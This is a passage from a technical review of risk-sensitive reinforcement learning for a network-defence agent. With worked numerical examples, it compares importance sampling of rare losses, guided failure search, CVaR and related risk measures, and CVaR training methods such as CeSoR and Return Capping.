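Suppose the designers make losses 100 times as frequent. The lean policy now loses the node in 10 per cent of episodes and the guarded policy in 1 per cent. Each loss gets a weight of 1/100, so the penalty of 2,000 counts as 20. The lean policy's average is 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8, exactly as before, and the guarded policy's is still 8.8. But the standard deviations fall to about 6 and 2, which gives

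n = 4 × (6² + 2²) / 0.8² = 250

The number of episodes falls from 27,500 to 250. This calculation applies the weight only to the penalty, because each policy's earnings are the same whether or not it loses the node. Weighting the whole return would also give the right averages, but the added noise would raise the number to about 590.

Leaving out the weights would be a serious mistake, because making losses 100 times as frequent would then have the same effect as raising L to 200,000. The guarded policy would score 9 − 0.01 × 2,000 = −11, so an agent that could switch the node off would do so.

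Designers are trying to find out the probability that a policy loses the node, so they cannot set it directly. They have to change the probability of an earlier event, such as an exploit succeeding, and must know that event's true probability to calculate the weight.

The weights can also cause problems in long episodes. Suppose an exploit succeeds with probability 0.001 on each step and the simulator raises this to 0.1. In reality, about 90 per cent of 100-step episodes contain no success. In the simulation, only about 1 in 38,000 episodes contains no success, and the weights for its 100 steps multiply to about 34,000. A weighted average of whole episodes would then depend heavily on episodes that the simulator almost never produces.

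*When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) avoids this multiplication by weighting each state according to how often it occurs in the long run. A neural network learns the weights. In a test estimating how often a two-stage queue overflows, this method was more accurate than the standard one. Corso and colleagues describe the simpler precaution of drawing some samples at the event's natural rate, which caps how much a poor choice of sampling rate can distort the results.

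### Choosing how often the event should happen

Frank and colleagues let the algorithm choose the sampling rate. For each state it estimates T, the part of the expected return that comes from rare events, and U, the part that comes from everything else. The simulator then produces the rare event with probability

|T| / (|T| + |U|)

Applying this to whole episodes of the lean policy with L = 2,000 would make the loss happen about 17 per cent of the time. A rare event that causes only a small loss would stay rare in training.

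The first tests of the method used small random systems in which the rare event had a probability of 0.001. Ordinary TD learning produced worse estimates than the new method, even with 2,300 times as many steps of experience.

The second test used a simulated telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. The network was a tree, so a single broken link cut it in two, and undelivered traffic brought heavy penalties. Each link failed about once every four years. The algorithm raised the failure rate to about once every 54 days and quickly settled on an estimate of the network's value. Ordinary TD learning reached the same value in longer runs, after its estimates had swung much more widely.

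In both tests, the algorithm only measured how good a fixed policy was. Ciosek and Whiteson (2016) used importance sampling to improve a policy directly. Their method, OFFER, also learns to sample more often the rare events that most reduce the noise in each update. They report that OFFER did much better than existing methods of the same type when rare events mattered.

### FIRE: learning when a backup is worth paying for

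*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach of Frank and colleagues to an agent that must choose its own protection. The agent manages a service, such as obstacle detection for a car, that runs on small servers close to its user. As the user moves, the agent decides whether to move the service to a nearer server. It can also keep a backup on another server in case the first fails.

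A backup lowers the reward in every period, while a failure has only a 0.01 probability per period. In the tests, the penalty was between 2 and 10 points for delays, and 4,000 with three servers or 15,000 with nine for an unprotected failure. An agent that meets failures at their natural rate may learn, after a stretch without any, that backups are not worth storing. Whether to store a backup is the same choice as the one between the lean and guarded policies, in another setting.

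FIRE trains in a simulator that starts with failures in half of all periods and then adjusts the rate using the same T and U calculation. It weights each update accordingly, so the agent should learn the policy that is best at the true failure rate. Siew and colleagues prove this for the version that keeps a separate estimate for each state-action pair, of which the nine-server task has 32,400. They also built a neural-network version for larger problems.

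In one state of the nine-server task, an agent using a simpler version of FIRE estimated the value of having no backup at −75.2. The estimate was −81.2 with a backup on the same server as the service, which makes sense because storing the backup lowers the reward and gives no protection. Putting the backup on a different server raised the estimate to −15.1. The order is right, but the sizes are puzzling, because a 1 per cent chance of losing 15,000 should by itself lower the expected reward in the next period by 150 points, twice the estimated loss from having no backup.

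Siew and colleagues then tested the trained agents with failures at their natural rate. FIRE had a lower average cost than an agent that could use backups but had trained without importance sampling. Its cost was higher in normal periods and much lower when a server failed. The neural-network agent trained without importance sampling still did better than agents that had no backups.

This supports position two, with some reservations. Siew and colleagues say that the competing agents learned policies little better than uniform or random ones and kept moving the service unnecessarily. Some of FIRE's advantage may therefore come from better training in general. The failures were also fairly common, at one in 100 periods, and they happened regardless of what the agent did. An attacker's success depends on the defender's earlier actions, so it is harder to change the rate of an attack without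 distorting the rest of the simulation.

### Searching for the failures

Another approach is to look for the situations in which an agent is most likely to fail. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, did this for a simulated car that had to avoid walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The median humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 episodes, and it had trained for fewer than 300,000. There were far too few falls to teach a second network which situations were dangerous.

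They got around this by using earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed much more often. A network learned to predict failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To find a failure in the finished agent, the program drew a set of starts, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes to find a failure, guided search |
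|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

These are medians over five agents. For the humanoid, the search took six minutes instead of 77 hours, or a little over an hour including training the predictor.

Estimating how often an agent fails takes more than finding one failure. Uesato and colleagues sampled risky starts more often and corrected for this with importance weights. To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three with 95 per cent confidence, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car.

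They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In random testing, 36 never fell, so the test could not distinguish between them. The guided method picked a version more than three times as reliable as random testing would have picked on average. A designer who has seen no losses from either the lean or the guarded policy has the same problem and could use the same kind of guided test.

The search works only if weak agents fail in similar ways to strong ones. A network defender that has learned to stop every simple attack might still lose to a complex attack that its earlier versions never survived long enough to face. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

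Designers can also put the failures they find back into training, but they then need to apply the importance weights again. Otherwise, the agent will learn as if disasters were much more common than they are.

Work on rare events has since spread to language models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) study failures that come from randomness in an agent's own choices, so there is no outside event to make more frequent. They instead alter the model's weights until the rare behaviour becomes common, then correct their estimate for the change. For events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in the settings where they could best check it. They tested models of up to about 2.6 billion parameters, small by current standards, and they measured the risk but did not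 train the models to reduce it.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) changes training to give more weight to rare outcomes with unusually high rewards. This helps a model that can attempt a programming problem many times and keep its best answer. An asset-protection agent cannot discard the episode in which it lost the node, so its training needs to give more weight to rare outcomes with unusually low rewards.

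### Failures that nobody modelled

The main objection to these remedies is that the designers must already know which losses they fear. FIRE needs both the true rate of server failures and a simulator that can produce them. Frank and colleagues thought an algorithm could learn such rates from data but expected this to be difficult in practice. A factory may have good records of hardware faults, but it is unlikely to have a reliable figure for how often a skilled attacker will reach its operational server.

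An error in the rate directly affects the result. The break-even calculation showed that the lean policy is the better choice at L = 2,000 if its true risk is half the designers' estimate. The weighted averages would still favour the guarded policy, and more simulation would only make the designers more confident in the wrong choice.

Defenders of oversampling can partly answer this objection. Designers who keep the simulated episodes can reweight them for several possible loss rates, without running new simulations, to see whether the policies' ranking changes. If the guarded policy ranks first at every plausible rate, the exact rate does not matter. Training at the natural rate doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to choose that rate for the simulator.

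These methods help less with failures that the simulator omits or handles wrongly. Emerson and colleagues found that only some kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty in the original CAGE 2 simulation. Making the others 100 times as frequent would have taught the defender that they were harmless. Guided search has a similar limit, since Uesato and colleagues searched only starting conditions that the simulator could already generate. The fear model needs no advance description of a catastrophe, but one must occur before the model can learn to recognise the approach of another. All these methods are therefore most useful against hazards that engineers already understand, such as failing servers and known exploits. If an attacker invents a new route to the operational server, sampling known attacks more often will not add that route to the training data.

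## Position three: judge the agent by its worst outcomes

Extra data on losses doesn't change the agent's goal, which is still to maximise its average return over all episodes. Under the lean policy, that average combines 999 quiet episodes with the one that goes wrong. People who hold the third position think this average is the wrong thing to maximise. They argue that if designers fear the worst few outcomes, known as the tail of the distribution of returns, they should score each policy on its tail and train the agent to raise that score.

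### Value at risk and CVaR

The two standard measures come from finance. For both, the designers pick a risk level α, the fraction of worst episodes they want to look at. Value at risk (VaR) is the return at the edge of that fraction. Writing G for the return of an episode,

VaR_α = the smallest value g for which P(G ≤ g) ≥ α

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. When α = 1, it is the ordinary mean, and as α falls towards zero, it approaches the worst return the policy could produce.

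VaR depends on where the tail begins but not on how large the losses in it are. At α = 1 per cent, the lean policy's VaR is 10 and the guarded policy's is 9, because both lose the node in fewer than 1 per cent of episodes. The lean policy therefore ranks higher, and it would still rank higher if L were 2 billion.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proposed optimising CVaR instead and found a way to calculate it without working out VaR first. They wrote their formula for losses. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give the version for returns:

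CVaR_α = max over y of { y − (1/α) × E[max(y − G, 0)] }

E is the expected value. For a given threshold y, the formula averages how far each episode falls short of y, counting zero for episodes that don't. It then divides that average by α and subtracts the result from y. The threshold that gives the highest value is VaR, and that value is CVaR.

For the lean policy with L = 2,000 and α = 1 per cent, a threshold of y = 10 means that one episode in 1,000 falls short by 2,000 points, so the average shortfall is 2. Dividing this by α gives 200, and subtracting that from the threshold gives 10 − 200 = −190. Thresholds of 0 and 20 give lower values, −199 and −1,180 respectively.

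Rockafellar and Uryasev's first paper assumed that returns vary smoothly, so an all-or-nothing loss needs care. For the lean policy, averaging every return at or below VaR includes every episode, since none returns more than 10, and gives the ordinary mean of 8. Averaging only the returns strictly below VaR gives −1,990. Neither is the average of the worst 1 per cent of episodes, which include all the losses and enough ordinary episodes to make up the 1 per cent. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compared several definitions that agree for smooth distributions and found that some lose their good mathematical properties when the distribution jumps. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends CVaR to such cases, and the formula above handles them correctly.

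### Coherence

The good properties are together called coherence, a term from *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999). A coherent measure of risk meets four conditions. A policy that does at least as well as another in every possible run never counts as riskier (monotonicity). Adding a guaranteed 5 points to every run lowers the risk by exactly 5 (translation invariance). Doubling all gains and losses doubles the risk (positive homogeneity). The risk of two assets held together is never greater than the sum of their separate risks (subadditivity).

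VaR can break the last condition. Suppose a factory has two critical nodes, each under its own lean policy, with independent losses. At α = 0.15 per cent, each node's VaR is 10, because the node is lost in only 0.1 per cent of episodes. But the factory loses at least one node in about 0.2 per cent of episodes, so the VaR of the pair is −1,980. A manager who checked each node's VaR separately would see no danger. CVaR gives about −1,323 for each node and −1,981 for the pair, which is better than the sum of the separate values, −2,647. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* notes that expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, is subadditive for every distribution, while VaR is subadditive only for normal distributions and a few other special cases.

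Subadditivity covers only the sum of losses that stay the same when two networks are joined. Joining them might let an attacker who takes a node in one network reach the other, which would change the losses, so subadditivity doesn't mean that joining them is safe.

### The same thing as a larger penalty

At α = 1 per cent, losses make up a tenth of the lean policy's tail and a hundredth of the guarded policy's:

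Lean: 0.1 × (−1,990) + 0.9 × 10 = −190

Guarded: 0.01 × (−1,991) + 0.99 × 9 = −11

The guarded policy wins by 179 points, against 0.8 under expected return. That looks like a strong argument for CVaR until one writes out the general formula. For a policy that loses the node with probability p, and otherwise earns the same in every episode,

CVaR_α = earnings − p × (L/α), as long as p is no larger than α

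This is the expected return with L/α in place of L. At α = 1 per cent, an agent maximising CVaR ranks these policies exactly as an agent maximising expected return would if the penalty were 200,000.

The equivalence follows from a theorem that Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025) restate in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*: a measure is coherent exactly when it equals the worst average over some set of altered probabilities. For CVaR, Godbout and Durand (2025) explain in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the alteration can multiply the probability of any event by at most 1/α. At α = 1 per cent, the loss becomes 100 times as likely. A designer who oversamples losses 100 times and forgets the correcting weights gets the same result.

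For a single all-or-nothing loss, then, CVaR at this level has the same effect as a larger penalty, and it can make it harder to see how large that penalty has become. Switching the node off scores 0 at every α, which is better than −11, so an agent that can switch the node off would do so, even though the node is worth running at L = 2,000. The guarded policy beats both the lean policy and a shutdown only while L/α is between about 1,111 and 90,000, so α has to stay above about 2.2 per cent.

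A supporter could answer that penalties in practice tend to be too small, as they were in the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined, and that CVaR guards against this. At α = 1 per cent, the guarded policy beats the lean one for any L above about 11. But a designer who suspects that L is too small can also raise it and then compare the new figure with the damage from losing the node.

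### When α is too small

A designer might reason that if the disaster happens once in 10,000 episodes, the agent should be judged on something rarer still. The scores for L = 2,000 show what happens:

| Risk level α | Lean policy | Guarded policy | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0 | 8.8 | Guarded |
| 10% | −10 | 7 | Guarded |
| 1% | −190 | −11 | Guarded |
| 0.1% | −1,990 | −191 | Guarded |
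| 0.02% | −1,990 | −991 | Guarded |
| 0.005% | −1,990 | −1,991 | Lean |

At α = 0.005 per cent, both tails consist entirely of losses, so how often each policy loses the node no longer affects the comparison. The only remaining difference is the extra point that the lean policy earns. The strictest setting in the table therefore selects the lean policy, even though it loses the node ten times as often.

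The altered probabilities explain the reversal. CVaR can multiply the chance of a loss by up to 1/α, but no probability can exceed 1. Once α falls to a policy's loss probability or below, the calculation already treats a loss under that policy as certain. A larger penalty doesn't help either, because it lowers both scores by the same amount. Godbout and Durand describe a lower α as leading to more caution, but in this example that is true only down to an α of about 0.01 per cent.

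*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) treats very small risk levels as a separate problem, in which the agent maximises the lowest total reward that could occur. This objective makes sense if some policy rules out the disaster. But if every policy carries some risk, as when an attacker is already inside the defender's network, all policies have nearly the same worst case, so the objective barely distinguishes them.

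Ordinary risk levels are less dangerous. Rockafellar and Uryasev mention three common choices, which correspond to α = 10, 5 and 1 per cent, all far above the loss probabilities in the worked example. But an untrained defender may lose the node in half its episodes, and if it improves to losing it in a fifth, its score at α = 1 per cent does not change.

### Losses of different sizes

CVaR is more useful when an attack can cause anything from minor damage to a cascade that spreads through the network. Suppose two policies each earn 10 points per episode. The first divides the network into small sections, and in 2 per cent of episodes an attacker breaks into one of them and does 100 points of damage. The second leaves the network undivided behind a stronger outer wall. Attackers get through in only 0.1 per cent of episodes but then do 2,000 points of damage.

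| | Expected return | CVaR at 5% | CVaR at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided network | 8 | −30 | −90 |
| Open network | 8 | −30 | −190 |

Both policies lose an average of 2 points per episode, and multiplying every penalty by the same number keeps their averages equal. CVaR at 1 per cent differs between them because it averages only the worst 1 per cent of episodes. Those are all small break-ins in the divided network, but they include every cascade in the open network.

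The 5 per cent column shows that variety in the size of losses is not enough by itself. Both policies suffer damage in fewer than 5 per cent of episodes, so CVaR at that level is again a scaled penalty. It adds something only when α is smaller than the probability of any damage, so that minor incidents fill part of the tail and severe ones still stand out.

Designers could also separate the two policies by making the penalty rise faster than the damage, for example with a 4,000-point penalty for a cascade that does 2,000 points of harm. This is the utility argument from position one, and it requires them to decide in advance how much worse each size of loss is. With CVaR, they choose α, and the threshold for a bad episode changes with the policy's results. This could be convenient in CAGE 2, where one long outage can reduce the reward as much as many short ones.

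### The entropic measure

Luo and Delage list several other risk measures that researchers use in reinforcement learning, including the entropic risk measure:

−(1/β) × log E[exp(−β × G)]

Here β (beta) is a positive number that sets the aversion to risk, and the logarithm is natural. The exponential turns a very bad return into a very large number before averaging, and the logarithm then brings the result back to the scale of the returns. As β approaches zero, the measure becomes the ordinary expected return.

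With β = 0.01 and L = 2,000, the lean policy scores about −1,299 and the guarded policy about −1,070. The losses dominate both averages, so each score is close to

earnings − L + (1/β) × log(1/p)

Unlike CVaR at a very small α, the entropic measure still rewards a lower probability of loss, but only logarithmically. Making the loss ten times rarer adds about 230 points whether the risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 or from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Under expected return, those improvements add 1.8 and 0.18 points. An agent maximizing the entropic measure would keep giving up large amounts of useful work to reduce an already tiny risk, until the chance of a loss fell to about one in 500 million.

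The scores are also sensitive to the choice of β. With β = 0.001, they are about 3.6 and 8.4, close to what expected return would give with a penalty of 6,400. With β = 0.01, the equivalent penalty for a sufficiently rare loss is about 48 billion. The measure also isn't coherent, because doubling every gain and loss doesn't always double the risk, so designers who changed their units from points to dollars would have to change β as well.

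### Judging the whole episode or every step

All the CVaR scores so far are for the return of a complete episode. Researchers call this static CVaR. Iterated CVaR, which some of them call nested or dynamic, applies the measure again at each step. In the notation of Deng and colleagues, with α for the risk level, the value of a state s is

V(s) = r + γ × CVaR_α(V(s′))

where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the uncertain next state. The calculation starts at the end of the episode and works backwards, so each step takes the worst fraction of values that are themselves averages over a worst fraction.

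The best policy for static CVaR may depend on what has already happened. In the threshold formula, the agent tries to keep its return from falling below y. Suppose restoring a machine reduces the return by 5 points. If the agent is on course to finish well above y, the restoration adds nothing to the shortfall, but if it is already below y, the restoration adds all 5 points. Two agents facing identical networks may therefore have to act differently if they collected different numbers of points earlier. Luo and Delage describe the usual remedy of adding the running total of rewards to the information the agent acts on.

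A plan that is optimal at the start can also stop looking optimal partway through. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) calls a policy time consistent if the rest of the policy is still optimal at every stage, whatever has happened so far. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give a small example in which static CVaR fails this test. An agent makes a move that gains 2 points with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it chooses between 0 points for certain and a gamble that gains 1 point with probability 0.9 and loses 2 with probability 0.1.

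At α = 10 per cent, the tail seen from the start consists of exactly those episodes that reach the second choice. The gamble averages 0.7 points over those episodes and the safe option averages 0, so the best plan is to gamble. But if the agent applies α = 10 per cent again when it reaches the second choice, the gamble scores −2 and the agent takes the safe option. To keep to its plan, it would have to raise α to 100 per cent at that point, which means judging the second choice by its ordinary average.

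The same thing can happen to a defender. Suppose an intrusion alert sounds in 1 per cent of episodes. Restoring the machine deducts 5 points and removes all danger, while ignoring the alert leaves a 0.001 chance of losing the node. Episodes earn 10 points and L is 2,000. At α = 1 per cent, ignoring alerts scores 8 and restoring scores 5 when judged from the start of the episode. When judged afresh after the alert sounds, ignoring it scores −190 and restoring still scores 5. An operator would probably think the agent reckless, although it was following the best plan for its objective.

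This example also shows where static CVaR stops being equivalent to a scaled penalty. An agent maximising expected return with a penalty of 200,000 would restore the machine. Under static CVaR, the cost of the restoration also falls in the tail, so it is scaled up along with the loss, and the agent still weighs the two at the original L.

*Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) attributes this kind of reversal only to the arrival of new information. Iterated CVaR avoids such reversals because the agent applies the same rule to the future at every step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) adds that the best policy under iterated CVaR depends only on the current state, so the agent doesn't need a record of past rewards.

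### How caution compounds

Iterated CVaR can make an agent extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extended their example with a chain of unlikely events that could end in a loss of 5 points. Even after the agent had reached the second choice, this loss had a probability of only 0.001. But each of the three events leading to it had a probability of 10 per cent, so at α = 10 per cent each of them made up the whole tail. The calculation therefore carried the −5 back through every step as if it were certain, and the agent chose a guaranteed loss of 4 points at the start to avoid it.

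They also compared the methods on a grid above a lava pit. Reaching the goal on the right earned 3 points, quitting on the left lost 2, and falling into the lava lost 15. Each move could knock the agent down a row, and moves towards the goal were twice as likely to do so. At α = 18 per cent, the agent that kept to a static plan headed for the goal from every square, even beside the lava. The agent that recalculated static CVaR at each step set out for the goal but turned back if it slipped. The agent using iterated CVaR quit immediately. At much higher or lower values of α, the three agents behaved more alike.

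In a second paper, *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) considered a danger that is the same on every step. If the chance of a loss per step is h, with h smaller than α, iterated CVaR raises it to h/α. Spread over 100 steps, the lean policy's risk is about 0.00001 per step. At α = 1 per cent, iterated CVaR raises this to 0.001, or about 9.5 per cent over the episode, which is close to the 10 per cent that static CVaR gives. So a long episode alone does not make iterated CVaR much harsher than static CVaR towards a loss that can happen in a single step.

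Static and iterated CVaR can give very different scores when an attack has to pass through several stages. Suppose the attacker must break through three barriers in turn. Each fails with probability 0.1 under the lean policy and 0.046 under the guarded policy, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.001 or about 0.0001 respectively. At α = 10 per cent, the lean and guarded policies score −10 and 7 under static CVaR, but about −1,990 and −191 under iterated CVaR, which raises the probability of failure at every barrier. Below about 4.6 per cent, the iterated calculation makes every barrier certain to fail under both policies, and the lean policy scores higher. Static CVaR shows this reversal only near 0.01 per cent, whereas iterated CVaR produces it at a risk level that many designers would consider moderate.

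Small setbacks can compound as well. Gagne and Dayan tested a series of stages that each gained 1 point with probability 0.9 and lost 1 with probability 0.1. Adding stages improved the static score, because a long run of bad luck became less likely. With α below 20 per cent, adding stages worsened the iterated score, because every stage counted as a likely loss. The iterated score could fall in the same way for a defender that occasionally restores machines, and the defender might give up on a network worth running.

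### Which version suits one critical node

Deng and colleagues consider iterated CVaR more protective because an agent maximising static CVaR may enter catastrophic states if the total return remains acceptable, whereas iterated CVaR keeps it away from them at every step. This is an advantage where a safe route exists. But in CAGE 2 the attacker starts inside the network and advances in stages. Iterated CVaR exaggerates the danger most in such situations, and can stop distinguishing a good defence from a poor one.

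Static CVaR is closer to what the factory's owner cares about, which is whether the node survives and what that costs overall. A trained policy can also keep to a plan that looks wrong halfway through, if nobody overrides it. The harder problem is tracking the running total of rewards. The defender would have to estimate it in deployment, because nobody sends it its rewards and it cannot always see which machines the attacker holds. Designers can instead use a policy that relies only on the current observations, as Luo and Delage do, though it may not be the best possible. They should also choose α before training, since Godbout and Durand found a task in which no single policy of the kind they studied was best for every starting risk level.

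The choice of α also depends on the length of an episode, which is arbitrary in a working factory. Suppose the designers treat 1,000 of the original episodes as one year, and the factory can lose the node only once a year but keeps earning afterwards. The lean policy loses the node in 63 per cent of years and the guarded policy in about 10 per cent. At α = 1 per cent, both tails consist entirely of years with a loss, so the lean policy scores 1,000 points higher, although the guarded policy still has the higher expected return. With the same α, the guarded policy scored higher when an episode was a thousandth as long.

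For one node and one all-or-nothing loss, designers are better off with an explicit L. They can check it against the cost of the loss, and it still works when the loss is too common or α too small for static CVaR to respond to the risk. Static CVaR is worth using when outages vary widely in length or attacks can cascade. But designers still need a rough estimate of how often each kind of loss occurs to tell whether their α isolates the severe losses, only multiplies the penalty, or makes CVaR insensitive to the risk.

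## Training an agent on its worst outcomes

The CVaR scores of the lean and guarded policies were calculated from known probabilities, but an agent in training must estimate such scores from a batch of episodes. If it is trained to improve the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, only about 1 per cent of the batch is directly relevant.

### The CVaR policy gradient

A policy gradient method gives the policy adjustable numbers, usually the weights of a neural network, that set the probability of each action. After every batch, the algorithm changes those numbers to make actions with good results more likely and actions with bad results less likely. In 2015, Tamar and colleagues published a version for CVaR, which works as follows:

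1. Run N episodes with the current policy.
2. Rank them by return and find q, the return at the edge of the worst fraction α.
3. Discard every episode that returned more than q.
4. In the αN episodes that remain, make the agent's actions less likely, in proportion to how far each return fell below q.

As a formula, with G for the return of an episode,

update = (1/αN) × sum over kept episodes of (G − q) × D

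where D is the change in the policy's numbers that would make that episode's actions more likely. Since G − q is never positive, the update can only discourage actions.

With N = 1,000 and α = 1 per cent, ten episodes remain. Under the lean policy, one of them on average is a loss. If exactly one is, the other nine each returned 10 points, so q is also 10. With L = 2,000, G − q is −2,000 for the loss and 0 for the other nine, so only the loss contributes to the update. The update makes every action in that episode less likely, including the sensible ones, because a single episode isn't enough to identify which action caused the loss. Batches without a loss produce no update. They make up about 37 per cent of the lean policy's batches and 90 per cent of the guarded policy's.

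The method also fails when losses are common. An untrained defender that loses the node in a fifth of its episodes has about 200 losses in the batch. The ten episodes the method keeps all returned −1,990, so q is −1,990 and the update is again zero. In this example, the agent learns only from batches with one to nine losses.

Real returns vary a little more than this, so the update is rarely exactly zero, but it then trains the wrong behavior. If a batch has no losses, the agent learns to improve its least profitable quiet episodes. If it has 200, the agent learns to earn slightly more in episodes where it loses the node anyway.

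### When good episodes go to waste

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) studies two failures of this method. One is the vanishing gradient, in which the worst returns are all equal and the update drops to zero. The other, which the paper calls blindness to success, occurs because the algorithm discards the best episodes, so the agent never learns from what worked.

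In a small maze, the agent gains 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to a limit of 32. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20 per cent of episodes and charges a random fee that averages 32 points. Across all episodes, the fee averages 6.4 points per crossing, less than the agent would lose through the detour's extra steps. The short route therefore has the higher expected return, but the detour has the better CVaR at α = 5 per cent.

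Early in training, about 70 per cent of episodes reached the target by the short route and 10 per cent by the long one. The algorithm discouraged the short route, and the long route's share rose to as much as half of a batch. But the long-route episodes scored well, so the algorithm discarded them all. After about ten updates, the worst 5 per cent of episodes in most batches were ones in which the agent wandered without meeting the guard or reaching the target. These all scored exactly −32, and learning stopped.

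| Method | Expected return | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR, the method of Greenberg and colleagues | 2 | −7 |

The standard CVaR agent beat the ordinary one on CVaR, but only by abandoning the target, much as a defender might switch the node off. A different type of algorithm, which learns the whole distribution of returns, also scored −32.

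Waiting longer would not have helped. Suppose a fraction β of episodes ties at the worst return, and β is larger than α. Greenberg and colleagues proved that the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

n × e^(−2N(β − α)²)

With 400 episodes per batch, α = 5 per cent and β = 25 per cent, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below 1 in 10 million. Larger batches lower this limit because they are less likely to contain only a small share of tied episodes. An untrained defender that loses the node in a quarter of its episodes, always for the same return, would be stuck in this way.

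### Starting with every episode, then narrowing

CeSoR makes two changes to the standard method. It starts with a risk level of 1, so that the agent learns from every episode, and lowers the level steadily until it reaches α four-fifths of the way through training. It also changes the conditions in which the agent trains. In the maze, a fifth of each batch has the guard's natural frequency and fee. For the rest, CeSoR uses the cross-entropy method, which makes the conditions that led to the worst returns more common in the next batch and applies importance weights to correct for the change.

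Neither change worked by itself. With the gradual risk level alone, the agent saw successful detours but came to prefer the short route. By the time the risk level was low enough to count against the short route, the agent had stopped trying the long one. With the altered conditions alone, it got stuck like the standard method. The combination worked because the agent could learn from its successes and also met the guard often enough to learn to avoid it.

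The other two tests used α = 1 per cent. In one, a car had to follow an erratic driver closely for 30 seconds without hitting it. That driver chose a new action 20 times per episode and braked hard with probability 0.002 each time, so about 4 per cent of episodes included hard braking. CeSoR kept a safer distance and reduced the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of episodes by 28 per cent compared with the other methods. The standard CVaR method did worse on this measure than training to maximise expected return.

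In the other test, the agent rented servers to handle users' requests, and demand surged in about one in 72 one-hour episodes. The ordinary agent normally kept four servers, CeSoR kept five and added more during a surge, and the standard CVaR agent kept eight at all times. CeSoR's worst-case cost was 44 per cent below the ordinary agent's and 17 per cent below the standard CVaR agent's. Its average cost was only 7 per cent above the ordinary agent's.

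To keep training stable, Greenberg and colleagues limited the importance weights to between 1/5 and 5, but this limit can distort the weights of rarer events. If a designer made the lean policy's losses 100 times as frequent, each loss should have a weight of 1/100. The limit would raise that to 1/5, so every loss would count 20 times too much and the agent would be more cautious than the designer intended.

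### Capping high returns

CeSoR requires control over the training conditions, which designers don't always have. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't need that control. The algorithm keeps every episode but counts any return above a cap C as C. The agent then maximises the ordinary average of the capped returns.

This gives the same best policy as CVaR if C equals the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR. Under any policy, the worst fraction α of episodes can contribute at most α times the best possible CVaR to the average, and each remaining episode counts as at most C. The policy with the best CVaR reaches both limits, so it has the highest possible capped average, and any policy that matches that average must also have the best CVaR.

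For a choice between the lean and guarded policies at α = 1 per cent, the right cap is 9, the VaR of the guarded policy. With L = 2,000, the capped averages are

Lean: 0.999 × 9 + 0.001 × (−1,990) ≈ 7.0

Guarded: 0.9999 × 9 + 0.0001 × (−1,991) = 8.8

The cap removes the extra point that the lean policy earns in quiet episodes, so the gap between the policies widens from 0.8 to 1.8. By the same two-standard-error rule, telling them apart takes about 5,400 episodes of each policy instead of 27,500, as few as with an enormous penalty. But capping does not make losses more frequent. In a batch without a loss, every episode counts as 9 points and the agent still learns nothing about protecting the node.

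Designers don't know the best policy's VaR in advance, so the algorithm estimates the current policy's VaR after each batch and moves the cap part of the way towards it. It never lets the cap fall below a minimum, often set at or slightly above the score of a policy that does nothing. With a minimum of 0, the score for switching the node off, an untrained defender that loses the node too often can still learn, because its quiet episodes count as 0 and its losses as about −1,990.

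Mead and colleagues tested Return Capping on a betting game, a road network, two versions of the guarded maze and a simulated moon landing. They compared it with the standard CVaR gradient and with CVaR-PPO, their modification of a widely used training algorithm to learn only from the worst episodes. They trained each method six times in the harder maze. Return Capping found the safe route every time. CVaR-PPO found it twice, took the guarded route once and failed to reach the target in the other three runs. The standard method never reached the target.

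Return Capping's advantage over CVaR-PPO was smaller in the other environments. On the road network, six of the eight CVaR-PPO runs did about as well as Return Capping, but the other two never learned to reach the destination. In the simpler maze, both methods consistently found the safe route, but CVaR-PPO needed about twice as much experience.

The choice of minimum cap made a large difference in both mazes. The value that theory recommends for the cap itself worked worst as a minimum, because agents settled for the short route before discovering the long one. In the moon landing, the do-nothing score did not work reliably either. Mead and colleagues instead used the CVaR of an agent trained to maximise expected return, which took another 400,000 training steps to obtain. The method does not require control of the environment, but designers may have to experiment with the cap.

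### Learning from quantiles

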